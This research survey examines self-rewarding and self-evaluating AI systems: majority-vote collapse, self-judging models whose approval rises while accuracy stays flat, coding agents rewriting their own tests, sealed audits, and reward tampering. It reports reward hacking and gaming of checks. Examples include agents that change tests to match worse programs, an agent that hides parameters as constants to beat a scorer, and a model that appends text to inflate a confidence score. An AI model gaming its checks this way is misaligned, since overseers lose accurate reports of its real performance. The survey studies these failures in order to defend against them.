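- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has probability 0.35 and one of 50 tokens has probability 0.005.
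- Two rewards for low entropy, meaning low uncertainty about the next token, led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of such rewards.

### Evidence against inevitable collapse

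Their own results don't support this conclusion as a general rule. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, whereas models trained on 512 or more did. The 32-problem and 512-problem results each held in three repetitions. Voting on a 40-problem competition test also improved accuracy without a collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and suggested a reason. Once all the solutions to a question agree, they earn the same reward, so the question gives training nothing more to reinforce. A small set of questions soon reaches this point, but a large set keeps supplying new questions on which the model can raise its reward by making its solutions agree. Giving the same answer to every question eventually becomes the easiest way to do that.

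How long rewards stay correct also depends on the starting model. He and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards left by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. A Qwen model already trained further in reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. They propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training with correct answers, and the collapse step was strongly related to that gain in seven models. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Finding that point requires an answer key, although they say the measure doesn't need one.

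In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, yet the model had improved on two other competition sets. They suggest that becoming more decisive helps on questions where the model already tends towards the right answer. Better formatting might also explain part of the improvement. A rise in test scores therefore does not show that the model's verdicts were correct. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved even under spurious rewards, but Zhao, Kang and colleagues found that random rewards caused a collapse.

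Some remedies need only a little outside information. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO as a labelled validation set and stopped training when accuracy on it peaked, which kept performance close to its best on all the other tests. They never used these labels as a reward. They also delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing these problems by how strongly the model's own votes agreed worked as well as choosing them with the answer key.

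*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats weak agreement as the danger. It proposes strict conditions for accepting a majority answer as a label, and adds negative labels that rule answers out. These filters remove weak majorities but let through a wrong answer when the model's samples strongly agree on it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round. It checks solutions with an external tool, which can overturn such an answer.

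### A model that judges its own answers

Voting doesn't work directly for essays, because they have no final answer to count. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues instead had a model give feedback on its own responses. Many methods now do this, often asking the model to judge an answer without a reference answer to compare it with.

Rewarding a model by its own verdicts can work well when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues trained models to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. Given 3, 5, 7 and the target 22, finding 3 × 5 + 7 takes some search, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as training began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered, and the share of solved puzzles kept rising. A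 model that had already been instruction-trained went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%. Although the verdicts came from the model, He and colleagues class the reward as external because they regard the check as close to a mechanical procedure.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied a less favourable case. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and then judged its own answers. Given the question, the answer and the written reasoning, it scored each answer from 0 to 1 and accepted those scoring 0.5 or more. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. Training used pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected, and made the accepted one more likely.

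Zhou also checked whether the model's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions exactly matched the correct ones. Neither the model nor the judge saw this check, and it had no effect on training. It was a sealed audit, an outside test whose contents and scores the system cannot see or change.

With self-training, the judge's approval rate rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8% over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The approval rate was already 51 percentage points above accuracy before training, and self-training widened the gap to about 74 points. On a subset of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The accepted wrong answers had become shorter and were well structured, but their arithmetic was wrong.

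Judges that took no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The figures below come from one run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Zhou calls this a shared blind spot. The three families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes were unrelated, so most of the agreement reflects how lenient each judge was and a smaller part reflects shared errors. Using unanimous approval as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

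A control experiment showed that the judge was the cause. Under the judge's reward, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact-match reward, keeping the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap changed by less than 1 point. But when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, approval rose substantially in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

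### How large the gap can get

The gap between approval and accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are to approve. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

approval = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f,

and subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − ar ≤ 1 − a.

Rounded figures from one run give 200 right answers and 800 wrong ones for every 1,000 questions. The judge accepts 97% of the right answers (194) and 91% of the wrong ones (728), for a total of 922. Approval is therefore about 92%, which is 72 points above the accuracy of 20%. The largest possible gap at that accuracy is 80 points.

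Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but in this form it can't fail, because no judge can approve more than 100% of answers. A version that uses the accuracy at the start of training could fail if training lowered accuracy, but it held in every setting in the table.

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
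| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3-4B, normal reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

The headline result comes from a model whose accuracy Zhou deliberately kept low by switching off its extended reasoning and asking for only a final answer and a short trace. With normal reasoning, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the judge was slightly too strict.

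A judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In the table's normal-reasoning run, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap stayed small because there were few wrong answers. Hard tasks can also keep accuracy low without any handicap. Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30% of LiveCodeBench programming problems with normal reasoning, but its judge's approval rate was 27.5 points higher. When Zhou let the judge choose among 16 programs for each problem, the gap for the chosen programs reached 59 points, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% with a single program to 29%.

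### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first tried to fix the judge by telling it to solve the problem itself and reject the proposed answer if it was unsure. On a 128-question subset, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then left the proposed answer visible but required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the proposed answer only if they matched. False acceptances fell to 1.2% on the same subset. Hiding the proposed answer completely gave almost the same rate on the full test set, where the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

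Neither judge had a reference answer, so both are ungrounded, yet the model could easily fool one and could hardly ever fool the other. How easily a system can exploit a standard therefore depends both on whether the standard uses outside information and on whether the answer under review can influence the verdict.

Suppose that the judge commits to an answer, S, that does not depend on the candidate, and accepts only an exact match. If it accepts a wrong candidate, S must be the same wrong answer, so the judge has made a mistake of its own. It follows that

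false acceptance rate ≤ P(S is wrong) = 1 − the judge's own accuracy,

where the judge's accuracy refers to the questions that the candidate got wrong. Independence matters because a judge that reads the candidate first might copy its mistake, and would then be wrong more often than when it works alone.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so the limit is 7%. The observed 1.2% is lower because the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the candidate, and most mistakes differ. The rate of 71.9% under the earlier instruction is ten times the limit, so that judge's verdicts were not independent of the candidates. The candidate may have influenced the judge's own solution, or the judge may have ignored the instruction to solve each problem and compare answers, and instead judged how the candidate looked.

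Independence may not explain the whole drop in false acceptances, because a judge that solves the problem may also reason more, which might reduce them on its own. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, whereas the model that solved the problems blind had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048.

The judge must also be able to solve the task. On the programming problems, committing first reduced the 8B judge's gap from 38 points to 23 but increased the 1.7B judge's from 59 to 64. The method works only when answers can be matched exactly, which excludes essays and most open-ended work.

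Zhou used the blind verdict as the training reward, and across three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented the model from learning to write convincing mistakes, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

### How far the bound explains majority voting

A vote resembles a blind judge, since the model writes each solution without seeing the others. A wrong solution earns a reward only if the label is the same wrong answer, so scattered mistakes are rarely rewarded, as with a judge that commits to its answer first (the "lucky hit" again). On AIME 2024, 63% of the first labels were wrong, but 92% of the rewards were correct, so at most 8% of all solutions can have been both wrong and rewarded.

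The vote is not fully independent, however, because each solution helps to choose the label that will judge it. Take the model that is right 60% of the time on a question with two answers. If five new samples set the label, a wrong solution earns a reward 32% of the time. If the solution is itself one of the five voters, only two of the other four need to make the same mistake, which happens with probability

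1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.52.

The solution's own vote raises its chance of an undeserved reward from 32% to 52%. With 25 voters, it raises that chance from 15% to 21%, and with 64 the effect is smaller still.

A larger problem is that each training step changes the model that produces the next labels. The bound limits false acceptances to the share of labels that are wrong, and after a collapse almost every label is wrong, so the limit is close to 100%. In Zhou's Gemma experiment, the blind judge was a separate model, so training Gemma could not change it. That experiment also lasted only two rounds, while voting took hundreds of steps to collapse.

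A judge therefore has to be both independent of the candidate and unaffected by the training. This helps to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority labels from the original model once and trained against that stored list. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes and reached about the same performance. Zhao, Kang and colleagues also froze the source of the reward, by having the original model score its confidence in each new answer. But around step 100, the model being trained learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the confidence score, and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model did the scoring instead.

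The stored labels existed before the solutions they were used to judge, so nothing the model wrote could change them. The scorer was frozen, but its scores still depended on the text of each new answer, so the model could search for text that the scorer would overrate.

Stored labels can't improve with the model. In the AMC experiment, the votes became more accurate as training went on, but labels stored in the first round would have kept that round's mistakes.

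## What happens when an agent writes the tests it must pass?

A coding agent that writes its own tests can rewrite them in every round, along with the program they check. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this setup in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using seven language models to write programs that play Atari video games. The models' weights did not change. Each run started with a weak program and an initial set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the current code, the test results and the record of earlier rounds, then submitted a new program and new tests. The tests gave the program a self-score between 0 and 1, typically the share of tests it passed.

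To measure true performance, Guo and colleagues ran each final program for 30 complete games under conditions the model could not see. For example, the game might repeat the previous move instead of making the new one. The table shows the results when the system adopted whatever the model submitted.

| Game | Random play | Human player | Best of the seven programs | Programs below random play | Lowest self-score |
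|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 19.1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −16.2 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 310 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 110 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 1,572 | 2 | 0.81 |

All 35 programs finished with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of them played worse than random. Guo and colleagues call this mismatch the "verifier-deployment gap".

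The count of 15 makes some of the failures look worse than they were. In Pong, six programs lost every point and scored −21, but random play wins only about one point every three games. One model, Qwen3.6-Plus, accounts for five of the 15. Self-scores and game scores also use different scales, so a pass rate of 1.00 does not correspond to any particular number of points. More seriously, the self-scores hardly separated good programs from bad ones. GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.00 in all five games, but its program scored 0 in Seaquest and more than twice the random-play score in Ms. Pac-Man.

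### Never finding a good program, or losing one

Guo and colleagues distinguish two failures. In a failure to discover, the model never finds a useful program, but its tests pass anyway, as in most of the Pong runs. In a failure to retain, the model finds a useful program but later replaces it with a worse one and changes the tests to match. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its test pass rate stayed close to 1.00 throughout.

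They also report that weaker models tend to overwrite good strategies, while stronger models are more stable but still misjudge the hidden conditions. Their figures give this only limited support. In a later comparison on Breakout, GPT-5.5 finished 9.5 points below its peak of about 17.

A sound comparison between the old and new versions of a program is enough to decide which to keep, but finding a better version requires information about what works. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a coding agent that had this information. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, also wrote a program to play Breakout, but it saw the real game scores and could inspect videos of the program's failures. The score rose from 99 to 387, 507, 839 and finally 864, the maximum.

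At 387 points, the program returned the ball reliably but had trapped it in a repeating path that hit no new bricks. It would have passed a test of whether the paddle met the ball. The stalled score and the video showed the problem, and Codex fixed it by making the program occasionally aim off-centre. Weng's agent had different tools and conditions from those in Guo and colleagues' experiment, where scores were much lower, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of seeing real scores.

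### Shared mistakes without cheating

An agent's tests can mislead it even when it isn't trying to cheat. In Weng's Breakout program, command 2 moves the paddle right and command 3 moves it left. Suppose an agent believes the reverse. It writes a program that sends command 2 when the ball is to the left, and a test that checks for command 2 in that situation. The test passes even though the paddle moves away from the ball.

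*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect in ordinary programming. Five language models wrote solutions to tasks from three standard collections, and the researchers kept only the faulty programs whose faults were not too obvious. The same models then wrote tests. A test counted as detecting a fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

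Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests the models wrote after seeing the faulty code. Giving the models the task description along with the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points, and asking them to reason step by step did not solve the problem. The tests written after seeing the code often triggered the faulty behaviour, which suggests that they missed the faults because they expected the wrong output. An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), also found that tests based on incorrect code passed incorrect code more often than tests based on correct code did (34.8% against 26.3%).

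A model's own tests can be too lenient because the expected outputs are wrong or because the inputs are too easy, and *Coding Triangle* (2025) separates these two causes. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed up to 40% more often than on the official tests. When the model wrote only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, its solutions passed at most 5% more often. Wrong expected outputs therefore seem to matter more than easy inputs, although these figures are the largest differences, not averages. The self-written tests still caught some errors.

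Whether the test writer has seen the program may matter more than who the writer is. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studies repairs that models make to programs when the software those programs depend on changes. A model that misread the release notes tended to write tests that agreed with its misreading. But tests written from a prompt designed for a writer who had not seen the repair accepted 16.1% of the same model's wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models'. The results give no evidence that models are worse at catching their own errors than those of other models. This fits the finding about judge models that commit to an answer before comparing it with the candidate's.

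### The sealed audit

Guo and colleagues compared several ways of protecting the loop on Breakout:

- The agent may change its tests only by making them stricter.
- The new program must beat a trivial program in a check the agent writes.
- The agent's own tests act as a gate, and the system restores the previous program and tests if the new program fails.
- A sealed audit decides whether to accept the new program.
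- The same audit decides, but the agent also learns the audit scores.

They call the sealed version SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. In each round, the system runs the current program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games. If b is the current program's average score and c is the new one's, the system accepts the new program when

c ≥ b − δ, where δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

The slack, δ, allows for small losses. Suppose δ_min is 1 and ρ is 0.1. If the current program averages 20 points, the slack is 2, so the new program needs at least 18. The agent can still use its own tests for debugging, but the system no longer uses them to choose what to keep.

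SEAL has four conditions, each of which blocks a different failure:

- The system fixes the audit games, so the agent cannot choose easy ones.
- The agent cannot see the games or the scores, so it cannot tailor its program to them.
- The agent learns only whether the system accepted its proposal, a single bit, so the audit score does not become a new target.
- After a clear loss, the system restores the previous program together with its tests.

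The games used to measure final performance are another separate set and never affect a decision. Pu and colleagues explain that even an accept-or-reject verdict guides later proposals, so a final report needs evidence that the loop has not already used.

Restoring the old version depends on having saved a copy. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested this with an agent that handled simulated airline customers. When they restored a saved prompt, the agent's behaviour returned to normal, apart from the usual variation between runs. When the system had to write its own reversal, the share of tasks with their original outcome was 16 percentage points below normal. While the changes were in use, they also altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks, beyond the usual variation. Restoring the old version later cannot repair those outcomes, which is a reason to run the audit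 before deployment, as SEAL does.

Small accepted losses can add up because SEAL compares each program only with the one before it. With the invented settings above, ten losses that each used the full slack would lower the score from 20 points to about 6.6. Also comparing each program with the best earlier version would prevent this.

### How strong is the evidence for the audit?

The table gives true Breakout scores as the mean of three runs, plus or minus half the distance between the best and worst run.

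| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial program | Own tests as gate | Sealed audit | Audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
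| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Timed out | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models had a higher mean score with the sealed audit than with no protection. If the audit had no effect, this would happen by chance once in 64 times. The size of the benefit is much less certain. With three runs, the lowest and highest scores must each be between two thirds and four thirds of the half-range from the mean. Gemini's worst audited run therefore scored at least 17, while its best unprotected run scored at most 9. But for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Doubao, the best unprotected run must have scored higher than the worst audited one.

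Requiring stricter tests lowered the mean for four of the six models, and so did requiring a win over a trivial program. Neither rule catches a fall from 17 points to 8. An agent can meet the first by making its tests stricter about situations that rarely arise in real play, and a program that scores 8 points may still beat a trivial one.

The evidence for keeping the scores secret is weaker. Revealing them made no difference for DeepSeek and lowered Gemini's result by only 2 points on average. Doubao had the largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7, but the best and worst of its runs with secret scores were 52 points apart. Ten rounds may also be too few for an agent to learn how to exploit the scores.

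The conditions in this comparison did not all have the same number of proposals, so some may have benefited from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller pilot with four models and equal numbers of proposals. Without protection, the average final score was 7.7 and the average loss from a run's peak was 6.9. With the agent's own tests as a gate, the score was 13.9 and the loss 0.5. With the sealed audit, the score was 15.4 and the loss 0.4.

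In the pilot, the ungrounded gate produced about four fifths of the audit's benefit, and for DeepSeek it did slightly better than the audit. Much of the benefit may come simply from refusing some changes and keeping the old version. But with the same gate, GPT-5.5 scored 19.9 in the pilot and only 7.2 in the main comparison, so the gate may not be dependable. Guo and colleagues conclude that some external boundary is necessary, but their results better support the narrower claim that an outside audit is usually safer.

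The audit also accepted a worse program in a longer DeepSeek run. The new program scored 14.2 in the audit, compared with 12.7 for its predecessor, but the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit rejected all 19 later proposals, which prevented further losses but left the system with the worse of its two good programs. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a way to reduce errors due to chance. An agent runs its old and new versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and the system reports any difference within two standard errors as noise. This method would not help if the audit games differed systematically from real play.

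Results from three other games were similar. The sealed audit raised the mean score in nine of 12 comparisons, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one. DeepSeek's score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 204 to 1,092. In Pong, however, DeepSeek and MiniMax lost every point with or without the audit, because neither model found a good program for the audit to keep.

Guo and colleagues limit their claims mainly to tasks where an agent must learn by trial and error what works. They suggest that a hidden set of tests could serve as the audit in programming, but report results only for Atari games. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) partially replicates their findings in a different setting. Language models built AI agents and wrote the evaluations for them, and 86 of 132 builds reached a nearly perfect score on their own evaluations. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the system kept a new version only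 if its score on its own evaluation (the self-score) rose. Self-scores rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, while scores on hidden tasks rose by 3.2. In six of 24 steps, the self-score rose but the hidden score did not change. The self-score overstated progress but still usually moved in the same direction as the hidden score.

### A limit on self-supplied evidence

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit for any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Let P₊ describe how likely each possible body of evidence is when the change is harmless, and P₋ how likely it is when the change is harmful. Then

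α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under P₊ and its probability under P₋. It is 0 if harmless and harmful changes produce the same evidence equally often, and 1 if they can always be told apart from the evidence.

The gate accepts a harmless change with probability 1 − α and a harmful one with probability β. Because acceptance is an event, the difference between these probabilities cannot exceed the total variation distance, so 1 − α − β ≤ TV.

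Suppose the only evidence is whether a change passes one test, which harmless changes pass 95% of the time and harmful ones pass 75% of the time. The distance is then 0.2, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8, and at least one must be 0.4 or more. A gate that accepts every change that passes the test rejects 5% of harmless changes and accepts 75% of harmful ones, so its error rates add up to exactly 0.8. Accepting every change regardless of the test result would reduce the first error rate to zero but raise the second to 100%.

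The agent's own evidence can be stronger than this. Five independent tests with the same pass rates would increase the distance to about 0.54, because a harmless change passes all five 77% of the time and a harmful one 24% of the time. Five tests that repeat the same mistake would leave it at 0.2. The same limit applies to outside evidence, such as an audit, if it barely distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not prove SEAL to be the smallest or only solution. They also don't estimate the distance in their Atari experiments, so the bound can't be used to work out how much of the failure there was unavoidable.

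*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives error rates for real test suites. Four models wrote tests from a specification alone, and the researchers ran the tests on a correct program written by people and on incorrect programs written for the same request.

| Model | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 87% | 131% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 32% | 96% |
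| GPT-5.6 | 70% | 49% | 119% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 17% | 74% |

A gate that accepted programs at random would have error rates that add up to 100%, so two of these suites did worse than chance. The sums are rough because the acceptance rates for wrong programs come from only 7 to 20 software projects per model, while the rejection rates come from a wider set. Still, they show that writing tests without seeing the program is not enough if the writer misunderstands the request. Some correct programs may also have failed because the tests required details that the specification left open.

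### Self-written tests that helped

Tests can improve when an agent revises them along with its program. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that revises both. Each version of the tests was checked against a correct program that the agent did not write. Over successive rounds, the correct program generally passed more of the tests. The tests also covered more of its code and caught more mutants, which are copies of a program with deliberate errors.

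Training can improve test writing too. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly trained a model to check its own code as well as write it. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one model in both roles, using the coder's right and wrong solutions to teach the tester about typical mistakes. The trained model's tests then provided the reward for training the original model, with gains competitive with those from correct, labelled tests. Because a different model wrote the tests in that last step, the model being trained could not make its own tests easier.

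When agents fix everyday software problems, the tests they write may make little difference to whether the fix works. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts to fix real software problems. A fix counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

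The researchers then encouraged two models to write tests and discouraged two others. The number of problems each model solved, out of 500, changed by 0 to 13, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The tests may still have helped. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer problems when discouraged from writing tests, and the margin of error includes a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points.

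The agents also used their test files to see what values the program produced. In all five models that wrote enough test files to analyse, statements that printed a value from the running program outnumbered those that checked it against an expectation, by about four to one for Claude Opus 4.5. An expected value comes from the agent and can repeat its mistake, while a printed value comes from running the program and can contradict what the agent believed.

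## Can a system drift when its standard is external and fixed?

A system can drift in several ways even when its standard is external and fixed. The score may leave out part of what people want. The agent may alter what the evaluator reads. A system that reuses one test for many decisions will also keep some changes that scored well by luck.

### A score that leaves something out

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a series of programs in which every accepted change raises the measured score and lowers the true score. Each program attempts 2k tasks and succeeds at a task by outputting 1. The true score counts every success, however long it takes. An evaluator has to stop at some point, so the measured score counts only successes within T steps.

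With k = 3 there are six tasks. The original program, p₀, solves all six but idles for T + 1 steps before each answer, so no answer arrives in time to count. Each change makes the program solve one of these tasks quickly but fail another that it used to solve slowly.

| Program | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
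| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The timed score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. A rule that accepts any change that raises the timed score keeps all three changes. The example involves no cheating, since the time limit stays fixed, the programs cannot tamper with the tests, and every counted success is real. The changes would also pass a sealed audit with the same time limit.

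Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. In the example, a limit of a little over 2T steps gives scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3, which reveals the decline. A system that ran this check every second round would find the problem at p₂ and could go back to p₀ if it had kept a copy. The longer limit is also finite, so the check would miss the loss of successes that take even longer. No one yet knows how fast a system could drift if its proposals adapted to the schedule of the checks.

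A more careful definition of the score cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose an automatic evaluator is meant to track true performance exactly, has to judge programs of every kind, and always reaches a verdict. Moser and colleagues prove that it must sometimes accept a change that is no improvement or reject one that is. Their proof uses a candidate program that runs the evaluator on itself. The candidate gives the wrong answer to its task if the verdict is "accept" and the right one if the verdict is "reject", so either verdict is mistaken. Keeping the evaluator's code secret makes such a candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.

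A time limit blocks this trick, because a candidate that ran the whole evaluation inside itself would run out of time. But it also makes the score a timed one, which allows the drift shown in the table. The theorem describes a worst case, so it doesn't rule out useful evaluators, and it doesn't apply to an evaluator that consults a person.

Ordinary scorers leave things out by accident. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) describes a research agent he ran on fourteen problems, mostly in quantum information, mathematics and computing. The agent tried to improve on an earlier solution in each of 104 recorded runs, and it raised the score it could see in 39 of them. Eight of those gains depended wholly or partly on a scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

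One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers, with size measured in adjustable parameters. The agent designed a network with five parameters. In the next session, after two and a half minutes of work, it reported a network with one, because it had rewritten the other four as constants in the program, which the scorer did not count. In another task, a search for planets, the scorer set no limit on credit for single dips in a star's brightness, and the agent submitted 240 of them.

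These runs improved the solutions but not the agent. Only one revision of the system's own instructions reached its acceptance test, and it failed because it doubled the cost, so the original agent produced every result. Ganesan also counted the eight loopholes himself, so the count would omit any he never noticed.

### An agent that alters what the evaluator reads

The realistic chess agent would not replace its utility function with "return 1", but it could still get a perfect score by changing the rewards that reach it.

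Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program, d, for the box. The world produces an observation, o, and the agent receives d(o). At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but an agent that seeks reward can program it to report a reward of 1 every time.

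Whether the agent does this depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r the average reward that the agent expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1,

which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using it is therefore better once P > 1/(2 − r). A chess agent that wins 60% of its games would use the box by the time it was about 71% sure that the box existed.

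The goal-preservation theorem does not rule this out, because the box leaves the agent's utility function, u₁, unchanged. u₁ equals the latest reward, and the box supplies a reward of 1 for every game. The box is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 6 for playing normally, so the realistic agent accepts it. The agent has kept its goal, but the problem is that this goal refers to the reward signal instead of to winning. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box either, since using it can provably increase expected utility.

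Changing the agent's aim does not always prevent constant use of the box. An agent whose goal depends only on observations can use the box to produce those observations. For example, an agent that seeks correct predictions can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the rest of the world from the output of a program it wrote. Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments, with proofs only where possible.

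They also consider an environment that can damage the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because the box provides the reward for as long as the agent survives.

One response is to define utility over the agent's model of the world, as in Hibbard's model-based utility functions. A chess agent of this kind would value the wins it believes took place, so a false reward message would not count as a win. The agent then needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but points out that an agent with a bad model has much simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

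In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two targets for this kind of interference: the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a reward, and the information that program receives. A chess agent could edit the scoring program so that losses count as wins, or it could leave the program alone and show it a false board. They ask when tampering would be an instrumental goal for an agent, meaning that it would help the agent get more of whatever it maximizes.

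They propose two principles that together remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering. To protect the reward function, the agent should score predicted futures with its current function, as the realistic agent does. To protect the inputs, the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world, not directly on what it observes. The agent then gains nothing by showing the program a false board, because it knows that the board is false.

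The second principle makes the standard less independent of the agent because the reward now depends on the agent's beliefs, so a mistaken belief can produce an undeserved reward without any tampering. It is also unclear how to apply either principle to an agent built on a language model, which usually has no explicit formula that a designer could replace to change how it values futures.

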